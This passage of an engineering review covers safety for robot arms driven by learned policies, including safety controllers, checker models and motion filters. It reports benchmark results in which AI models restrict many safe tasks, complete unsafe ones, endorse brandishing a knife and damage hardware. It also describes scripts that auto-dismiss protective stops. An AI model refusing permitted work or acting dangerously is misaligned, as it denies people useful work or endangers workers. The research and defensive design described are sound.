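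ASTM's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the complex function in this example, and may be disoriented or unconscious. In May 2016 the system recovered an aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground while the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to pull up.

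The aviation precedent is good evidence for the architecture, but aircraft have an easier version of the problem because terrain is mapped and does not move, and climbing is nearly always safe. A Collins Aerospace slide deck, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), extends the method to learned components and allows that they may still contain surprises, as long as these cannot affect safety. ASTM cautions that designers should not use the method to make up for a poor complex function. It also notes that when the committee wrote the text, regulators had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions.

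### From the policy's output to the joints

A VLA instructed to put a bracket in a tray runs on a computer with a graphics processor next to the robot, such as the AI Accelerator, an add-on from the Danish cobot maker Universal Robots. The network outputs a chunk of target positions for the next second. A driver program fills in the points between them and sends joint targets over a network cable to the robot's controller, which on Universal Robots' e-Series arms takes a new target every 2 ms. The motion controller converts each target into torques, and the drives in the joints set the motor currents to match.

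The safety controller measures the arm's motion at the end of this chain, so its limits also apply to commands from a faulty driver or an intruder. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system*, a list of e-Series faults, shows that the controller monitors each joint's position and speed, tool and elbow speed, tool orientation, virtual walls called safety planes, joint torque, momentum and power. The joints also send it safety messages, and losing too many in a row is a fault. The controller intervenes by stopping the arm and never corrects the command.

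The list also includes limits on stopping time and stopping distance. These are valuable for SSM because they stop the arm from moving too fast to brake within a set distance, say 0.20 m. The integrator can then use that distance in the separation formula, whatever the policy does. When one of these limits trips, Universal Robots suggests first checking that the payload setting matches the mounted load, so a wrong setting could undermine this protection too.

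Learned policies can also trip the limits without endangering anyone. If a new chunk begins 1 cm from where the arm is and the driver doesn't smooth the transition, the target moves 1 cm in 2 ms, or 5 m/s. Universal Robots attributes some force faults to similarly jerky targets caused by noisy sensors or irregular timing in external control.

### Interference and common causes

The third step of the argument is to show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one part of the system cannot disable another. If the policy and the safety controller share a computer, the policy's software could overwrite the memory that holds a speed limit, flood the link to the joints, or occupy the processor so that a safety check runs late. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 5 cm if the check runs 50 ms late. Separate hardware removes most of these routes for interference, but if the two share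 partitioned hardware, developers have to show that the partitioning blocks each one.

Two parts can also fail together without affecting each other, because something they share has failed. Designers handle the loss of shared power by making the arm stop. A shared clock is a less obvious risk. If it ran 25 percent fast, the motion controller would play a 1.0 m/s trajectory at 1.25 m/s, while the safety controller, dividing distance by the same wrong time, would still calculate 1.0 m/s. If the policy and the person detector share a camera, glare could hide a worker's hand from both at once.

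ISO 13849 addresses such common-cause failures with a checklist that awards points for measures like physical separation, different technologies in the two channels, and protection against heat and electrical noise. A category 3 design needs at least 65 points out of 100. The score concerns the channels of the safety function, so a good score does not prove that the policy's computer is independent of them. An integrator can test that by cutting the computer's power in mid-motion, overloading its processor, unplugging its network cable and sending it malformed data. The safety functions should trip at the same limits each time, and the arm should stop within the distance already measured.

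### Settings that the policy's software can change

Running the safety controller on separate hardware does not make it independent if it takes its data from the policy or the program running it. Payload is the clearest example. Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* explains that the robot program should update the payload whenever the gripper picks up or releases a part, and warns that wrong values can lead to incorrect movement, protective stops and unsafe operation. The safety controller rejects a payload outside the range allowed for that robot model, but it has no comparable check that a value within the range is correct.

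In Universal Robots' worked example, a 0.8 kg gripper picks up a 1.35 kg part, which moves the combined centre of gravity from 52 to 132 mm from the flange. If the program doesn't update the payload setting, the controller doesn't account for 13 N of weight. This could hide up to 13 N of the force on a hand under the gripper, nearly a tenth of the 140 N limit. If the program leaves the setting high after a release, the arm overestimates the force and stops too early. A policy can cause either mistake by failing to grasp a part that the surrounding program assumes it has.

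The integrator should therefore not let the policy control the payload setting. A conventional program can choose the setting from a short list of approved parts and confirm the choice by weighing the part after a small lift. If the choice can't be confirmed reliably, the integrator can subtract the weight of the largest possible payload error from the force limit. With parts up to 1.35 kg, that leaves 127 N, which could be workable in most cells. With an error of 8 kg, it leaves only about 62 N, and ordinary movements might trip the limit.

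Other settings raise similar questions.

| Setting | Effect of a wrong value | Protection to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of gravity | The arm subtracts its own weight in the wrong direction when it estimates contact force | A value fixed at installation, which scripts cannot change |
| Tool position | A tool 20 cm longer than its setting can pass 20 cm beyond a boundary | Tool dimensions stored in the protected safety settings |
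| Zero point of the force sensor | Zeroing the sensor during contact hides the existing force | Safety functions that don't use the adjustable reading |
| Manual or automatic mode | Manual mode permits changes to programs | A key switch or a safety-rated input |
| Safety limits | The arm moves outside the assessed envelope | A password, confirmation by a person and a checksum |

Outside software can change several of these settings. ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has a driver for Universal Robots arms that lets an external program set the payload, zero the force sensor and change the tool voltage, as documented in ROS's *Script Command Interface*. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* describes a text interface on the robot's network with a command that switches between manual and automatic mode. The command also disables the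 password that normally protects the mode. Universal Robots says the command is meant for devices such as card readers, which should be close to the robot.

The limits themselves have better protection. A remote command can load an installation file, which contains the safety configuration, but the load fails if a person still has to confirm the safety settings. The robot also raises a fault if the safety system's checksum differs from the user software's. Universal Robots blocks many remote commands unless the robot is in remote control mode. This restriction helps less in a cell with a learned policy, because an outside computer needs that mode to start programs.

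A small gateway between the policy's computer and the robot can block most of the remaining ways the policy could interfere with the safety controller. It passes on joint targets and gripper commands in a fixed format and drops everything else. Safety signals should travel by a separate route. Universal Robots' *ProfiSafe Technical Guide for e-Series* describes one in which a safety PLC, a certified industrial controller, commands a stop or activates a set of reduced limits over a safety-rated protocol. A laser scanner wired to that PLC can slow the arm without any message passing through the policy's computer.

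### A separate controller or a shared chip

If a cobot has its own safety controller, engineers can prove its independence simply by unplugging the policy's computer and checking that the limits still work. Some developers want to run the policy and the safety controller on one module, which saves wiring and weight and shortens the delay between a camera image and a stop. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that NVIDIA announced such a platform for robots on 22 June 2026. It runs on IGX Thor, a computer module with a large graphics processor and 14 CPU cores. The humanoid maker Agility Robotics was the first to adopt it.

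NVIDIA, which sells IGX Thor, claims that it contains a safety island, a small processor physically isolated from the main one, with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. Separate clocks would prevent the shared-clock failure described above. NVIDIA also lists memory protection, firewalls on the chip's internal network, a watchdog for the graphics processor and monitors for voltage and temperature.

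Software can also separate the policy from the safety functions. One version of Halos Core, the platform's safety operating system, adds a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. Linux runs the policy in one virtual machine, and QNX, a real-time operating system with a long record in certified products, runs safety functions in another. This separation is weaker than the island's because both virtual machines use the same main processor and memory, and their independence depends on the hypervisor and the hardware protections under it. But the island has far less computing power, so it is suited to comparing speeds with limits but poorly suited to running a network that detects people.

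NVIDIA rates the island "SIL 3 capable", but that rating covers only one component. A safety function also needs a sensor and a circuit that stops the motors, and the failure rates add up. With illustrative rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the sensor, 10⁻⁸ for the logic and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the stopping circuit, the total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. Improving the logic tenfold would change the total by less than 2 percent. NVIDIA gives SIL 2 for the safety protocol that links cameras and other sensors to the module. SIL 2 would be enough for a cobot's usual PL d target if the rest of the chain meets it.

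NVIDIA has published too little evidence to fully support its certification claims. It says it has more than 30 certificates and assessment reports from its work on vehicles, and that Halos Core is certified to automotive standards. It also says the German testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed compliance for both vehicles and robots, but it does not give certificate numbers or say which versions they cover. Both configurations of Halos Core are in early access, and the application note on using the platform for safety requires a non-disclosure agreement. Dotson reports that NVIDIA's inspection laboratory will help partners prepare for certification by outside bodies, so a robot maker still has to obtain its own. An integrator should ask for the certificate, the exact hardware and software versions it covers, and the safety manual that lists its conditions of use.

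Updates are also harder to isolate when the policy and the safety functions share a chip. A new graphics driver or a heavier network changes the load, temperature and memory traffic around the safety functions, so someone has to show that the partition still protects them. Updating a policy on a separate computer leaves the safety controller's hardware and software unchanged. A cobot that already has a certified safety controller therefore gains little by moving its speed and force limits onto a shared module. The module makes more sense for functions that need heavy computation, with the cobot's own controller enforcing the limits independently.

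### Stopping the arm and holding the load

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, and the brakes stop the arm. Category 1 stops the arm under control and then removes the power. Category 2 also stops the arm under control but keeps the motors powered, so the arm holds its position and can resume quickly.

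The choice of stop category affects the people nearby. If the brakes take 50 ms to grip after a category 0 stop, a joint under load could drop by up to about 1 cm, which matters if a hand is underneath. The arm may also leave its planned path, because no controller coordinates the joints as they slow down. In a category 2 stop the motors can still produce force, so a safety function has to monitor that the arm stays still.

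A safe stop must also keep the gripper from dropping its load. A vacuum gripper drops its load if the stop cuts the air supply, and an electric gripper may open if it loses its voltage. A 2 kg casting that falls 0.5 m lands at about 3.1 m/s, ten times the speed permitted for a Franka Emika Panda arm against a trapped hand. Designers therefore use grippers that stay closed without power, or a valve that retains the vacuum. ROS also exposes the tool voltage to outside programs, and changing it could release a part without moving the arm.

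Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that when the system withdraws a robot's permission to act, stopping halfway through an action can create new risks. An arm might have a heavy part half inserted in a fixture, or be holding a container tilted over a tray. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance, withdraw permission at random points in testing and compare the robot's behaviour with the plan. This is practical for a programmed task with a dozen steps. A robot running a learned policy can stop in many more configurations, so the integrator will find it easier to restrict the task to parts that are safe to hold anywhere in the envelope.

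The arm can retreat automatically, but a simple conventional program has to control the retreat, because ASTM requires an assured recovery function. The retreating arm may also hit a person standing behind it. If a hand is trapped, the cell needs a way to free the person without waiting for the policy, such as an arm compliant enough to push away.

### Restarting the policy and avoiding nuisance stops

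After a stop, a policy should not execute the actions left in its last chunk, because the scene may have changed and somebody may have pushed the arm aside. If half a second of motion remained at 0.25 m/s, the stored target could be 12 cm away. Before the arm moves again, the driver should delete the old chunk, set each joint's target to its measured position and request new actions based on current images. The arm should then speed up gradually.

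A person should decide when the robot resumes after a contact, because software can release a stop without knowing what caused it. ROS's *Dashboard client* offers outside programs a service that dismisses a protective stop and makes the user responsible for resolving the cause first. A developer tired of interruptions can write a script that calls it after every stop. If the stop came from a hand caught under the gripper, the policy might then press down again, and each press could stay within the force limit while the hand remained trapped. On Universal Robots arms, after more than 50 protective stops of one type on one joint within eight hours, the operator has to wait at least five seconds to unlock the arm remotely. The delay draws a person's attention to the problem, but a script can wait five seconds too. The gateway should block the command, and the reset button should be outside the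 arm's reach with a clear view of the cell. Under SSM, the cell may resume automatically once the scanner confirms that the person has left.

Frequent stops also tempt operators to loosen the limits. If a policy causes 40 stops in a shift and each lasts 30 seconds, the cell loses 20 minutes, and raising the force limit looks like a quick fix. But many stops have ordinary causes that can be fixed on the policy's side without changing the safety settings. Universal Robots' *CODE 162* identifies a wrongly specified payload as the likely reason for one type of protective stop, and jerky targets cause others. For example, the driver can cap the policy's speed at 80 percent of the monitored limit, so that small overshoots don't reach it.

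ASTM asks designers to set the trigger threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate, record that rate in the specification, and prevent rapid switching back and forth. In an SSM cell, this switching happens when a worker stands at the edge of the stop zone. Stopping the arm at 1.40 m and letting it resume only at 1.60 m prevents this.

Another reason for the integrator to count stops is that they wear out mechanical parts such as relays. ISO 13849 estimates the life of these parts from the number of times they operate. If one in ten relays fails dangerously by a million operations, the mean time to a dangerous failure is about 4,200 years at 10 operations a day, 240 working days a year. At one operation a minute for 16 hours a day, it is about 43 years. A policy that makes the relay switch every minute therefore shortens this time even if no setting changes, so the integrator should compare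 the logged stops with the number used in the safety calculation.

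## Hazards that speed and force limits do not cover

A separate safety controller limits the harm a learned policy can do only if every motion within the controller's speed and force bounds is acceptable. It does not measure how sharp, hot or full the object in the gripper is, so a robot cell can injure someone even when every safety function works correctly.

### Injuries at permitted speed and force

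A cobot's safety controller estimates force but not pressure, which also depends on the contact area. If the gripper presses a 1 cm² pad against a trapped hand with the permitted 140 N, the pressure is 140 N/cm². If it instead presses a sheet-metal edge 1 cm long and 1 mm thick against the hand, the contact area is 0.1 cm² and the same force produces 1,400 N/cm². A blade sliding across the skin cuts at even lower forces.

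Some tools injure people with almost no force. A soldering iron at 350 °C burns skin at a light touch. The rim of a 125 mm grinding disc at 11,000 revolutions a minute travels at 72 m/s even when the arm is still. A protective stop halts the arm but not the disc or the heater, unless the integrator has wired the tool's power into the same stop. Stopping the arm can also create a hazard, because a heat gun that was sweeping across a surface then heats one spot.

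Liquid can spill even when the gripper holds its container upright. If the arm accelerates steadily at 5 m/s², the liquid's surface tilts by about 27 degrees, and in a cup 8 cm wide it rises 2 cm at one side. A monitored limit on the tool's orientation prevents a policy from tipping the cup over, but the integrator can't use that limit if the task is pouring. Liquid also keeps flowing if the arm stops in mid-pour.

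A policy may also open the gripper at the wrong moment. An object released at 2.0 m/s horizontally, 1 m above the floor, lands about 0.9 m away at nearly 5 m/s. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the worker may be far enough away that the object lands short of them, but a part that rolls or shatters could still reach them. Under power and force limiting (PFL), the arm moves more slowly, but the worker's foot may be directly below the object.

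Two arms can trap a hand in a way that neither arm's limit covers. Suppose the hand is a spring of stiffness $k$ between two equal arms, each with effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$. They close at $2v$ and their combined effective mass is $m_R/2$, so the peak force is

$$F = 2v\sqrt{k\,\frac{m_R}{2}} = \sqrt{2}\;v\sqrt{k\,m_R}.$$

An arm that clamps a hand against a fixed table at speed $v$ produces a force of $v\sqrt{k\,m_R}$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the hand and $m_R$ is the arm's effective mass. If two identical arms clamp the hand between them, each moving at the highest speed permitted for clamping against the table, the force is 41 percent too high, about 198 N instead of 140 N. To stay within the limit, two Franka Emika Panda arms would each have to slow from 0.31 to 0.22 m/s. If each arm has its own safety controller, neither controller has data on the other arm's position.

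An assessment of where the arm could clamp someone can become invalid when people move furniture near the robot. The controller stores its boundaries relative to the robot's base, so if a worker parks a trolley beside the cell, the arm may trap a leg against the trolley without crossing a boundary. A height limit on the gripper can also fail, because a 40 cm rod in the gripper can reach a worker's eyes while the gripper stays below head level.

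The contact limits also do not account for repeated contact, such as when a policy retries a failed grasp every five seconds and bumps the same wrist 120 times in ten minutes.

### Choices that move to run time

In a programmed cell, the assessor can examine the one blade or cup the robot handles and specify a guard for it. With a general-purpose policy, the object, the grip and the task may all change while the cell is running. Twelve objects on a bench and six places to put them give 72 combinations of object and place. Putting a phone on a hot plate is hazardous, although the arm moves in nearly the same way when it puts the phone harmlessly in a tray.

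In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full in open environments, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or not pointing a knife at a person. This definition fits machinery safety badly, because a risk assessment starts from a list of hazards. The integrator can either simplify the cell until its hazards can be listed or rely on a model to recognise hazards as they arise.

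### How well models recognise the hazards

Sermanet's group at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, the first large test of this ability. They took hospital injury reports and ordinary photographs from homes and offices, and used generative models to add dangers to the scenes, such as a chainsaw on a table. A model then had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable in the scene. The best-scoring model agreed with the benchmark's labels 84.3 percent of the time, using a prompt with safety rules that another model had derived from such data. The test measures judgement about text and images and involves no robot motion.

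The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to the problem an integrator faces. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point at objects in 164 images that the robot could handle. The models pointed at a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, and most errors concerned whether the gripper suited the object. The same generation of models did much better at recognising danger in written accident scenarios, where the three leading ones identified the type of injury 92.3 percent of the time on average.

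Those models date from 2025, but newer ones still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 decisions based on generated images and video frames. Each time, the model had to choose a response (such as proceeding, refusing, adding precautions or calling a person), identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got all three right for 56.1 percent of single images and 61.5 percent of sequences. It seldom proceeded when it should have intervened (4.6 and 3.4 percent of such cases), but it restricted 49.2 and 42.1 percent of safe tasks. Most of these unnecessary restrictions would reduce a factory's output rather than injure anyone. More worryingly, on sequences that called for precautions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling 27.1 percent of the time even after it had chosen the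 right response and identified the risk.

A policy can also act dangerously even when its underlying model has the relevant knowledge. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that need almost the same motion, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. In simulation, π0 finished 36 percent of safe tasks and 33 percent of unsafe ones, and in 61 percent of the unsafe runs it reached the point just before the harm. Counting only completed harms would therefore have classed some runs as safe when the policy merely lacked the skill to finish the task.

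The pattern held on a real Panda arm, where π0 completed 46.0 percent of safe tasks and 39.6 percent of unsafe ones, with 100 trials for each instruction. Chen's group then added training demonstrations in which the arm approached the scene and withdrew. After that, π0 completed only 0.4 percent of unsafe tasks and did no worse on the safe ones. In simulation, the failures that remained after the same training were mostly on tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked nearly alike. The tasks were household ones, a soft mannequin stood in for an infant, and the researchers did not measure contact force or pressure.

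General-purpose language models that control a robot arm through software tools have similar weaknesses. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six such models four unsafe instructions on a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials each. Four of the six usually refused to stab a baby doll, but none refused more than 5 percent of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water. The models seem to recognise violence against a human shape far more readily than a fire risk.

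*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured harm over a wider set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, including potential harm such as carrying a knife over a hand. Across six models, the harm rate ranged from about 9 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 on the real arm. A commercial service, PokeBot's RoboAPI, caused harm in 59 percent of 39 runs with a simulated UR5e.

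In the tests on the real arm, four of the five models never safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed a small knife to a person, and often they did not start the task. Not starting is safer than an unsafe attempt, but a model that does not start can score well on harm and still be useless for handing tools to a worker.

None of this work shows how hard or how often a policy would strike a worker. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores contact force, but in simulated scenes without people. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, found much room for research that assumes physical interaction with humans. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do.

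### Hardware damage and the Figure AI lawsuit

Experiments on real arms have shown some evidence of uncontrolled motion. Leet and colleagues relay a report that a policy based on GPT-6 Astra performed several unsafe actions, damaged the hardware and eventually halted the tests. In Zhu's trials, Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and a camera on the arm's wrist. Zhu's group left GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, out of the main physical tests to protect the operators. These were collisions with equipment, which speed and force limits are designed to contain.

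The best-known allegation of danger to people concerns a humanoid robot. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that the company "gutted" the safety plan he had presented to prospective investors and dismissed him after he complained.

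Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. Thubron's article reports the filing and the company's denial but no ruling, and it contains no force measurements or test method, so the allegations can't support a number for how hard such a robot hits. Even if true, they concern excessive force, which an enforced limit should prevent, and not what a robot could do within that limit.

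### Removing hazards from the cell

The most dependable protective measures work whatever the policy does. An integrator can fit a gripper whose jaws hold only the intended part, so the policy can't pick up a knife or a mug. The part itself may still have sharp edges, and the customer loses some of the flexibility that justified using a learned policy. If the robot can change tools automatically while running, a conventional program should choose the tool instead of the policy.

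Guards suit tools that must be dangerous to work. A spring-loaded shroud can cover a blade until the tool presses against the work, but it also retracts if the tool presses on a hand lying there. The integrator can address this with a fixture that keeps hands out and a safety function that powers the tool only inside a small monitored zone. Cutting the power makes a grinding disc safe once it stops spinning, but a soldering tip stays hot for some time.

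A whitelist, or list of approved objects or instructions, is strongest when it is physically enforced. If only three kinds of bracket can reach the bench, the policy has nothing else to pick up. Workers put down phones, drinks and knives, so the cell needs a closed feeder or a raised rim as well as a rule against leaving things there. A camera that recognises approved objects is weaker because it can mistake one object for another. The list must also cover combinations, since a phone and a bowl of water may each be acceptable, but putting the phone in the water is not.

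Instructions need the same care. Leet's group asked a robot to put "the black brick" in the water without mentioning that it was a battery, so a filter for dangerous words would have missed the instruction. A fixed menu of instructions excludes such phrases, but the policy may still pick up the wrong object.

A weight check catches a part that is too heavy, but it does not catch a 300 g knife in place of a 300 g bracket. A barcode on the tray does not show whether somebody has dropped the wrong item into it. The two checks are more useful together, as long as a conventional program keeps the arm at the pick-up point until both pass. The ASIMOV-2.0 results are a good reason not to let a model estimate the weight from camera images. To count these checks as risk reduction in the risk assessment, an integrator must also show that the sensors and logic reach the required performance level.

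### Checking the plan with a second model

A second model can check the scene and the proposed action, and block the action if it seems dangerous. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests using such models to flag hazardous or vague instructions and to decide when a person should clarify. Chen's group tested the idea using Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as the second model.

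| Hazard category | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a policy proposes one plan in 1,000 that could injure someone, and the cell handles 500 tasks a day. At its error rates for personal injury, the judge would miss one such plan about every 29 days and wrongly block about 110 safe tasks a day. The safe tasks in the experiment closely resembled dangerous ones, so an ordinary shift would probably bring fewer false alarms. Many missed plans would hurt nobody, but the miss rate is still far above what PL d allows.

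Zhu's group obtained better results with checks at three points: before the task, before each action, and before the arm opens its gripper or pours. At each point, a fast model scores the safety of the proposal from 0 to 1, and the software blocks it if the score does not exceed a threshold. In 276 simulated runs, the checks reduced GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.2 percent to zero. GPT-6 Luna's fell only from 61.2 to 12.7 percent, because weaker planners proposed more unsafe actions and some passed the checks. On the real arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, but at 95 percent confidence each model's true harm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent.

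The checks also use the same written safety rules and camera images as the planner they supervise, so a missing rule or a hidden hand can mislead both. Between reviews, a long motion that neither opens the gripper nor pours gets no further check, so avoiding a knife swing towards a hand is left to the planner.

Lindahl (2025) reports that several language models judged it acceptable for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers, and that the researchers advise against letting such models be the only system controlling robots in manufacturing. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the same team calls for independent certification, as in aviation or medicine. Adding a second language model to check the first would not provide that certification, because the second is uncertified too. An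 integrator can use one to reduce how often a dangerous plan reaches the arm, but should choose the guards, the gripper and the objects within reach as if the second model were absent.

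## Checking each motion with a safety filter before it is executed

A safety filter is software between the policy and the robot that checks each planned motion and alters or replaces it if it could be unsafe. Worst-case limits slow a cobot down because they have to cover every motion the arm could make. The filter checks only the motion the policy has just output, using sensor measurements of where people are, so the arm can move fast across an empty table and slow down only where it could meet a hand. The certified safety controller still enforces its own limits below the filter.

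### How SARA shield checks a motion

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes SARA shield, a filter that Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich. It relies on reachability analysis, which means computing every position that something could reach within a given time. The filter starts with the arm at rest, which counts as safe, and repeats one cycle at every control step (every 6 ms on the group's robot):

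1. It turns the policy's action into a target and computes a trajectory towards it.
2. It takes the first control step of that trajectory and appends a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop on the same path.
3. It computes every position the arm could occupy during this short motion, and every position each part of a person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm executes the step. If they do, the arm executes it only if its kinetic energy is below the threshold for that body part and type of contact.
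5. If the check fails, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

The filter accepts a step only with a verified stop, so the arm always has a stop available, even if the policy's next output is nonsense. The filter expands the person's computed region at 1.6 m/s from the last measured position and adds margins for measurement error and delay. If the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, the region around a hand extends about half a metre. The arm's region is much narrower because the filter already has the arm's path.

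An arm is allowed to hit a free hand harder than a trapped one, so the filter has to determine whether the arm could clamp the person. It treats clamping as possible whenever the body part can reach a fixed surface or a second link of the arm, unless the gap is wider than the body part, the arm's design keeps the two links apart, or every point on the link is moving away from the surface. The filter has to check every point because the far end of the link could be swinging towards the surface while the nearest point moves away. If two hands could touch, the filter treats them as one body part with their combined thickness, because a 5 cm gap is too wide to trap one hand 3 cm thick but could trap two.

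### Energy thresholds

For a contact on link $i$, the filter computes the energy

$$T_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{\mathsf T}E_i\,M(q)\,E_i\,\dot q,$$

where $\dot q$ contains the joint speeds and $M(q)$ the arm's inertia in its current posture. The matrix $E_i$ sets the speeds of all joints beyond link $i$ to zero, because a spinning wrist adds nothing to a blow from the elbow. The thresholds, in joules, depend on the shape that touches the person:

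| Body part | Blunt | Wedge | Edge | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Lower arm, free | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Upper arm, free | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chest, free | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Face, free | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Any of these, clamped | same as free | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The group calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg for one contact point on its robot arm. At that mass, an edge may contact a free hand at up to 0.42 m/s and a trapped hand at up to 0.10 m/s.

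The columns measure different kinds of harm. The blunt values come from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, whose limits are based partly on pain. The values for sharp shapes come from experiments on animal tissue that looked for skin damage. This explains why the table allows a wedge four times as much energy as a blunt surface against a free hand, although the wedge would presumably hurt more. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds 1,080 experiments that used pig tissue in place of a human hand or finger. Glancing impacts needed more energy than perpendicular ones to cause an injury. Tests on people have not yet confirmed these thresholds.

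The 0.49 J threshold for blunt contact with a trapped hand also leaves little safety margin. With the tissue stiffness of 75,000 N/m that Svarny and colleagues used, it allows a peak force of about 271 N, which is just under the 280 N permitted for a brief impact and nearly twice the 140 N permitted for a sustained clamp. The arm therefore has to release the hand quickly, which SARA shield leaves to a separate reaction. In the group's tests, a force sensor on the gripper triggered this reaction within 0.1 s.

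### What the group measured

Thumm's group tested contact on instruments instead of people. For clamping, they drove the arm into a force gauge that imitates human tissue, using four tool shapes and five body parts, with five impacts for each combination. None of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the filter allowed.

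The pendulum results are weaker evidence than the force readings because a pendulum takes up only part of the arm's energy. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, an effective mass of 4.26 kg transfers only about two thirds of its energy to a 1.1 kg pendulum, so the arm could have exceeded the limit by half without being detected. A 4.1 kg pendulum would take up nearly all the energy in an elastic collision, but the group suspects that the collision was not elastic.

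People took part only in the comparison of working speeds. The group recorded six people doing five table-top tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. It then simulated a pick-and-place arm moving among the recorded people under each method, and measured how far the arm got as a share of the distance it would have covered without protection.

| Method | Distance covered (blunt tool) | Mean computation time | Provably safe under the group's assumptions |
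|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 0.22 ms | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
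| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

Sorting contacts into free and clamped ones accounts for ten percentage points of SARA shield's result, and using a sharp tool barely changed that result. On the real arm, with a person working beside it, the filter reached 93.7 percent, against 55.9 percent for stopping at the last moment. This is a large improvement on the earlier version of the filter in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), which slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact, so the last 10 cm of a handover could take 20 s.

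In all these trials, the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path. The figures therefore measure how much time the filter adds, not how well a learned policy would work when the filter keeps interrupting it.

Measurements of contact with people are scarce. The robot in *ContactRL* (2025) takes objects directly from a person's palm, using a policy trained for contact and a filter that limits the arm's energy. The force stayed below 10 N in all trials. These touches were gentle and intended, so little can be inferred from them about a fast arm that accidentally hits a hand.

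### Control barrier functions

SARA shield either lets a step through or brakes. Another family of filters adjusts the command by as little as possible, using a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. For example, $h$ could be the distance to a person minus a required gap. The filter permits a command $u$ only if

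$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds and the robot starts in the safe set, it stays there. Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's, so a harmless command passes through unchanged.

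With $\alpha(h)=10h$ per second, an arm 10 cm from the boundary may approach it at 1 m/s, and an arm 1 cm away at only 0.1 m/s. An arm moving at 1 m/s when it is 10 cm away would have to start braking at 10 m/s² to stay within this limit. If it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it will overshoot the boundary even though the filter checked every command. The barrier therefore has to account for the arm's braking ability.

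### A barrier function derived from the separation rule

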